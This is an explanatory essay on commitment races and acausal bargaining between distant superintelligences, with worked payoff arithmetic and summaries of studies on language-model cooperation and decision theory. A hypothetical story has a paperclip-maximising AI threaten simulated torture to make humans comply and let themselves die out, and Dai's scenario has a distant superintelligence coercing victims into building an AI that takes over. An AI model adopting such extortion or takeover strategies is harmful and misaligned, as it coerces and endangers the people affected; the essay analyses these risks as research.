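When two agents bargain across worlds, neither can commit first by the clock. If two events are so far apart that light couldn't get from either one to the other, special relativity doesn't fix their order, because observers in relative motion disagree about which came first. *Acausal trade*, an introductory article, also mentions agents in separate branches of a quantum multiverse, who have no common timeline at all. In both cases, the agents can race only in logical time.

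Besides having no court or reputation to rely on, such agents can't renegotiate. A reader of Kokotajlo's post on commitment races imagined someone who realises, just after a deal has collapsed, that his reasoning was at fault. If the other party is still in the room, he can apologise and pay something to make amends. But if the other party is in another world and modelled only the first hundred steps of his reasoning, seeing his mistake on step 101 makes no difference. The boomerang protocol can't help either, since its delay depends on a shared record of who committed when.

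Ann could make herself easier to predict by leaving the decision to a short program that Ben can work out in full. But Ben still has to predict whether Ann, who is far more complicated than the program, will obey it. A nearby partner could test this in stages, by reading the contract and handing over a little at a time, while Ben has to predict all of it at once.

In bargaining across worlds, Ann doesn't know that Ben exists. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* points out that an agent knows only what it can deduce about a distant partner from its model of the wider universe, including how others there would think about such trades. The commenter therefore finds it misleading to describe acausal trade as a deal between two agents with specific models of each other. Ann is choosing one policy for dealing with everyone who might be modelling her.

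### Why Kokotajlo expects a sharper race

Kokotajlo singles out acausal bargaining as a particularly dangerous case. Ann can hide her doubts and pretend to be committed on the road, but across worlds, according to *The Commitment Races problem*, many others may be observing her thoughts and acting on what they see. Bluffing then fails, because anyone who models her reasoning also finds her doubts. Only a real commitment will influence them, and she is under constant pressure to make one before thinking further.

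The reader who imagined the late apology had assumed that the first rule of acausal trade was to become extremely intelligent and think carefully before simulating anyone. Kokotajlo replied that this might well be a good rule, but AIs won't automatically follow it. He added that thinking about acausal trade is in some sense already engaging in it. If others are modelling Ann while she works out her bargaining strategy, they are responding partly to her preparations.

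Whether Ann should commit also depends on how many other agents she expects to face. In a single game of Chicken, she does better to commit if 12*r* − 11 is greater than *v*, where *r* is the chance that the other agent discovers her commitment and yields, and *v* is the benefit of further thought. If she expects a single policy to govern *n* such encounters, she does better to commit when *n*(12*r* − 11) is greater than *v*. At *r* = 0.95, a hundred encounters make committing worth 40 more than waiting, before counting *v*. With only a 1% chance of a single encounter, committing is worth 0.004 more, which is less than almost any benefit from further thought.

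A large universe therefore gives a confident agent a much stronger reason to hurry. But it doesn't make the agent's confidence any more reasonable, and at *r* = 0.9 Ann expects to lose 20 over the hundred encounters. She also has less evidence for her estimate than a driver who has watched other drivers. Her evidence is general theory, the history of her own world and whatever distant minds she can simulate.

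Kokotajlo also lists acausal bargaining as a case in which commitments are especially credible. That credibility, like the failure of bluffing, depends on how detailed the agents' models of each other are. If Ben has only a rough idea of what agents like Ann do, he can't detect her doubts or verify her commitment. To do either, he would have to pick out her civilisation from all those that might exist and reproduce much of her reasoning, which may take an enormous amount of computation. The race Kokotajlo describes is therefore most plausible between very powerful agents, or when a powerful agent models a simple one.

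### Refusing to look

Another reader of the post objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it, and that the other side can refuse to learn. A driver can wear a blindfold to counter an opponent who might throw out the steering wheel. If both drivers wear one, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. The reader then suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps to tell a blindfolded driver whether the other car has swerved.

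Kokotajlo answered that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold. The scanner gives its owner a way to avoid a crash, and so a reason to yield. Each driver's best choice of equipment depends on what they expect the other to bring, so both may guess wrong and crash. The reader replied that leaving the scanner at home helps a driver only if the other driver knows about it, so the drivers again face the problem of communicating.

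The reader thought the objection becomes even stronger across worlds. Ann can destroy the channel on her own by not simulating Ben, so no game takes place unless both expect beforehand to gain from it.

Kokotajlo replied that this blocks observation in only one direction. Ann can't see Ben, but Ben can still see Ann, so she could still influence him by making a commitment. Refusing to look is itself a move in the race, because it commits her to acting on her prior in the hope that others will notice and adapt to her.

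How well Ann's refusal to model Ben protects her depends on what happens by default. If Ben is offering a trade and Ann never models him, no trade happens and both stay where they started. But with the archive, Ann has to decide whether to keep one even if she refuses to think about Ben, and his decision affects her either way. If each refuses to model the other and hopes the other has done the modeling, neither keeps an archive.

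Her refusal partly protects her against threats. An extorter who models her and finds that she never learns of threats has nothing to gain by making one. Like Yudkowsky's refusals, hers fails against an extorter who committed without checking.

By refusing to look, Ann also misses trades with honest partners. Suppose such a trade is worth 1 to her, while discovering an extorter's threat would leave her 20 worse off. She should look only if the chance of finding an extorter is below one in 21. Nobody gains by threatening an agent known to ignore threats, so it can look for trading partners much more freely.

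### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, published on 12 April 2025, argues from the same idea. It begins with a story set in 2050, in which a friendly superintelligence simulates alternative histories. In half of the simulations, an AI that values only paperclips has taken over the Earth. The humans study one of these AIs and find that it is addressing them. It expects some civilisations to simulate it. It threatens to simulate them once it has grown, and to torture them if they aren't making enough paperclips.

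Shutting down the simulation wouldn't help, since a similar AI may exist elsewhere. The humans check the AI's code, find that it would carry out the threat, and start making paperclips. The AI also demands that they let themselves die out. It has worked out that this extra demand makes them more likely to comply, because making paperclips without dying out now looks like a compromise. Usually they agree to both.

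According to the post, the humans erred by looking before they had committed. They should first have committed never to concede to a threat, and to answer any harm with half as much harm to the aggressor. The AI would then have simulated them and found that it couldn't gain by threatening them.

If both sides commit before they look, they may of course commit to incompatible demands. The post tries to limit the damage with a rule for sharing a pie. Each side fixes the share it will take without knowing what the other has chosen. If the demands add up to more than the whole pie, each side does two things:

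1. It destroys whatever the other side holds beyond the share that its own demand left over.
2. It then destroys a further half a point for every point by which it falls short of its own demand.

Suppose both demand 51%. Each demand leaves the other only 49%, so both drop from 50% to 49%. Each is now 2 points short of its demand and destroys 1 point of the other's share, which leaves both with 48%. They are then 3 points short, so each destroys another half a point, and this continues until both have 47%.

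Together, the two rules imply that each side gets its own demand minus twice the overlap. If both sides demand 51%, their demands overlap by 2 points, so each gets 47%. If both demand 60%, each gets 20%, and if both demand two thirds, neither gets anything.

The second step discourages greed. Without it, if Ben demanded 51%, Ann would get 49% whether she demanded 49% or 70%, so she might as well demand 70% in case he had asked for very little. With it, demanding 70% gets her only 28%, and Ben gets 9%. If Ben asked for only 30%, demanding 70% gets her 70%, but demanding 49% would still get her about 59%, because a backup rule splits any unclaimed pie. So demanding 70% is better for her only if she thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that he asked for so little.

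The author withdrew part of the argument within four days, in the two notes about accidentally imagining the other side and about exceptions that reward ignorance. After the second note, the author no longer believed that an agent could easily resist acausal influence by committing before it simulated others.

A narrower claim survived, and the arithmetic supports it. If both sides commit and their demands overlap a little, the rule stops the overlap from leading to disaster. According to the post, the overlap should be small because superintelligences will understand each other's biases and find the middle. But to do that they have to think about each other before they commit, which goes against the post's own advice. If they follow that advice, they can rely only on general principles.

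Distance also makes the rule harder to apply. Ann can't destroy part of what Ben has in his world. She can only do less for him in her own world, or damage something there that he cares about, and he will adapt to this only if he predicts it.

### Strength at home and threats from elsewhere

Another objection to Kokotajlo's post is that bargaining position rarely matters much compared with raw power, including intelligence. Suppose the best outcome Ann could have is worth *M* to her, and Ben can do her *X* of harm. However skilfully he threatens her, he can't push her below *M* − *X*, because at that point she would do as well by refusing. If *X* is small, he can't extract much from her, and if it is large, he is probably so strong that her cooperation hardly matters to him. The reader who made this argument concluded that blackmail matters only between agents of similar strength, or where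 destroying is much easier than creating, and considered both unlikely.

The reader allowed for one exception, acausal trade between universes, while doubting that such trade is real. The exception makes sense because power in one universe doesn't extend to another. An AI that could easily overpower humanity on Earth has no need to bargain with it, and the April 2025 post's author agreed when someone raised this point. The author thinks commitment races arise when a hostile superintelligence and a friendly one are on opposite sides of the universe. Neither can take anything from the other by force, so each can get only what the other chooses to provide.

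The size of *X* then depends on what Ann values. If she cares only about her own world, and is sure that she isn't in one of Ben's simulations, nothing he does can hurt her and *X* is zero. If she cares about suffering wherever it occurs, he can threaten to create some. Caring about distant events therefore makes trade across worlds possible, but also exposes an agent to threats.

Kokotajlo agreed that raw power is generally more desirable than a strong bargaining position, and that threats may matter little on Earth if one AI becomes far stronger than everyone else. But he didn't think this removed the problem, because agents that can make commitments will still have reasons to make them too early, and even the strongest AI on Earth may have distant agents to deal with.

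Dai has described how much a victim of such threats might lose. People who exploit others today have to keep them alive to work, avoid making them so miserable that they rebel, and pay for surveillance. Parfit's slave-owner had to keep his slave's life worth living. A distant superintelligence could escape all these limits by demanding that its victims build an AI that shares its values and let that AI take over. Victims who gave in once would have nothing left to bargain with.

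This worry came up in an exchange about whether AIs would handle threats better than people do. Dai thinks people handle them badly. Governments often negotiate with terrorists, film heroes regularly give in, and many people obey threats of hell that Dai considers empty. AIs that learned from humans, or deferred to them, might be no better. Dai can imagine a top tier of superintelligences, built by unusually wise or lucky civilisations, that cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else they can.

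Kokotajlo expects something milder. He points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem, because governments suppress it and make more benign demands of their own, such as taxes. But he shares some of Dai's concern. He thinks a good part of the probability that AI leads to really nasty conflict comes from scenarios where AIs defer to human judgment on these matters.

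The comparison with kidnapping works less well across worlds, where no government can arrest the kidnapper. Distant agents could agree to withhold cooperation from known exploiters, but they would have to predict who the exploiters were and trust each other to keep the agreement. Dai's scenario is also demanding. The victims must be able to model a stranger's values in enough detail to build a powerful AI to the stranger's specification, and they must do so before they adopt a policy of ignoring threats.

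### Whether distant agents would reason alike

Two updateless agents with different priors can disagree about whether to help each other, even though some people expect superintelligences to avoid these problems by being updateless. An updateless agent may help a distant civilisation because it chose its policy from a prior under which it might have been in either place. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's utility by 1 and raises the other side's by 3. If Ann's prior gives equal weight to being the helper and being the one helped, a policy of helping is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 to her, so she helps. If Ben's prior gives a weight of 0.9 to being the helper and 0.1 to being the one helped, the same policy is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6 to him, so he doesn't help.

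Soto's estimate of less than 50% also covers this problem. Most superintelligences would have to agree on a high degree of updatelessness and step behind roughly the same veil of ignorance, so that they could trade with every kind of intelligence, including humans. Those that met physically would also have to reach efficient deals without falling into commitment races. Soto adds that strong updateless commitments, as people currently understand them, would probably make matters worse.

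An agent may also have a reason to settle its policy early other than getting ahead of others. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, argues that such an agent will give something up to get some kinds of evidence about how closely its choices match those of others. Suppose again that Ann loses 1 by helping and gains 3 if Ben helps. If her helping raises the probability that he helps by *c*, her expected gain from helping is 3*c* − 1, which is positive if *c* is above one third. She thinks *c* is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0. The average is 0.3, so she doesn't help. If she could find out which figure was right, she would help in the first case and gain 0.8, so the information is worth 0.4 to her.

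Finnveden notes that other evidence would predictably lead her to estimate a very small correlation. Calculating exactly what Ben does would have this effect, as it did for Dai's stronger agent in the prisoner's dilemma, and she would stop helping. She therefore does better to settle her policy before she learns too much, but she doesn't need to settle it before Ben does. If both stop learning early, both help, and neither loses anything to the other. A race begins only when the two sides want different terms, so an agent can have good reasons to limit its learning without being in one.

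Experiments with language models offer some evidence about how artificial agents reason in such cases, although the models tested share a world and often much of their training. Chan accepted that one experiment, whose main example was OpenAI's GPT-5, had shown superrational tendencies, meaning that a model cooperates because it expects others to reason as it does. Some recent models think about acausal decision theories in such games, which seems to help them at least avoid defecting against identical copies. But Chan argued that cooperation at a distance between different models also requires other capabilities, possibly quite advanced ones. A model that simply assumes others think as it does may cooperate with one that defects, and there was some evidence that GPT-5 could be exploited in this way.

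Later work supports the distinction between resembling another agent and merely hoping to resemble it. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. The models responded to the correlation they inferred, and identity made no further difference. The study also found that model families responded in opposite ways to identical instructions to be rational, which suggests that agents may struggle to predict each other from the idea of rationality alone. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played once, whether or not they reason at length first. These results are compatible, since a model that sees no link between its choice and its opponent's has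 no superrational reason to cooperate.

Training can also change which theory a model favours. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. Afterwards it was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct, even though the question was abstract. Causal decision theory counts only what an action physically causes, so it recommends defecting against a twin.

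*Acausal safety*, a Manifund funding proposal by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen, argues that such tendencies could become permanent. An agent that follows causal decision theory will want its successors to follow something similar, and early AIs may influence what people believe about a subject most of them know little about. The proposal claims that humanity could lose all its resources if it handles acausal interactions badly, or multiply the value it creates if it handles them well. Thomas Larsen, who helped fund the project, thought it fairly likely that the work would make no progress, and was unsure whether progress would help. The experiment with Kimi makes the first step of the argument more plausible, but nobody has shown that a preference acquired this way would survive in a much more capable system.

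### What belief alone can do

Kokotajlo wrote that commitment races might be a big problem "especially if acausal trade turns out to be a real thing". That depends on whether Ben would have predicted something different if Ann had chosen differently. A reliable match between a choice and a fact doesn't establish this, as in the case of Gibbard's prizewinner, who couldn't change a sum by marking another answer. Defenders of acausal trade reply that Ben's prediction and Ann's choice come from the same reasoning, so she should decide as though she were choosing both.

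Trade benefits Ann only if Ben's conduct depends on hers in the relevant sense. If it doesn't, she loses 1 by helping him and gets nothing she wouldn't have had anyway. Committing early gains her nothing either, because he would have kept the archive or left it to her regardless.

A race can cause losses if both agents believe they can influence each other, even if they can't. If Ann refuses to keep an archive because she believes her refusal will make Ben keep one, and Ben refuses for the same reason, neither world has an archive. An agent can yield without even believing in the influence. One that follows causal decision theory will keep an archive if it predicts that nobody else will, just as it would respond to any other fact about a distant place. It would see no point in making a commitment to influence Ben, but it could lose to an agent that made one.

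Threats also work when the target believes in an extorter that doesn't exist. A civilisation that wrongly believes a distant superintelligence will punish it may build the AI that Dai describes and lose everything. Dai gives the example of people who already obey threats of hell.

Ann has good reasons not to act on such a belief. If she can imagine an agent that punishes her for not making paperclips, she can equally imagine one that punishes her for making them. Suppose that complying would leave her worse off by 1 unit, and either punishment by 1,000. She should comply only if the probability of being punished for refusing exceeds the probability of being punished for complying by at least one in a thousand, and someone who knows almost nothing about distant agents has no basis for believing in such a difference. Once she has made her decision, an extorter would also prefer not to spend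 resources on punishing her. She has little reason to expect it to carry out the threat unless her model of it is good enough to show that it would.

Both reasons rest on her ignorance, so they weaken as she learns more about who is out there and what they want. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* calls the underlying question open and says no direct argument is available to settle it. Threatening people today would be nearly pointless because they know so little about distant minds. A superintelligence that could simulate many such minds in detail would need a better defence than ignorance, and would have to adopt it before running the simulations.
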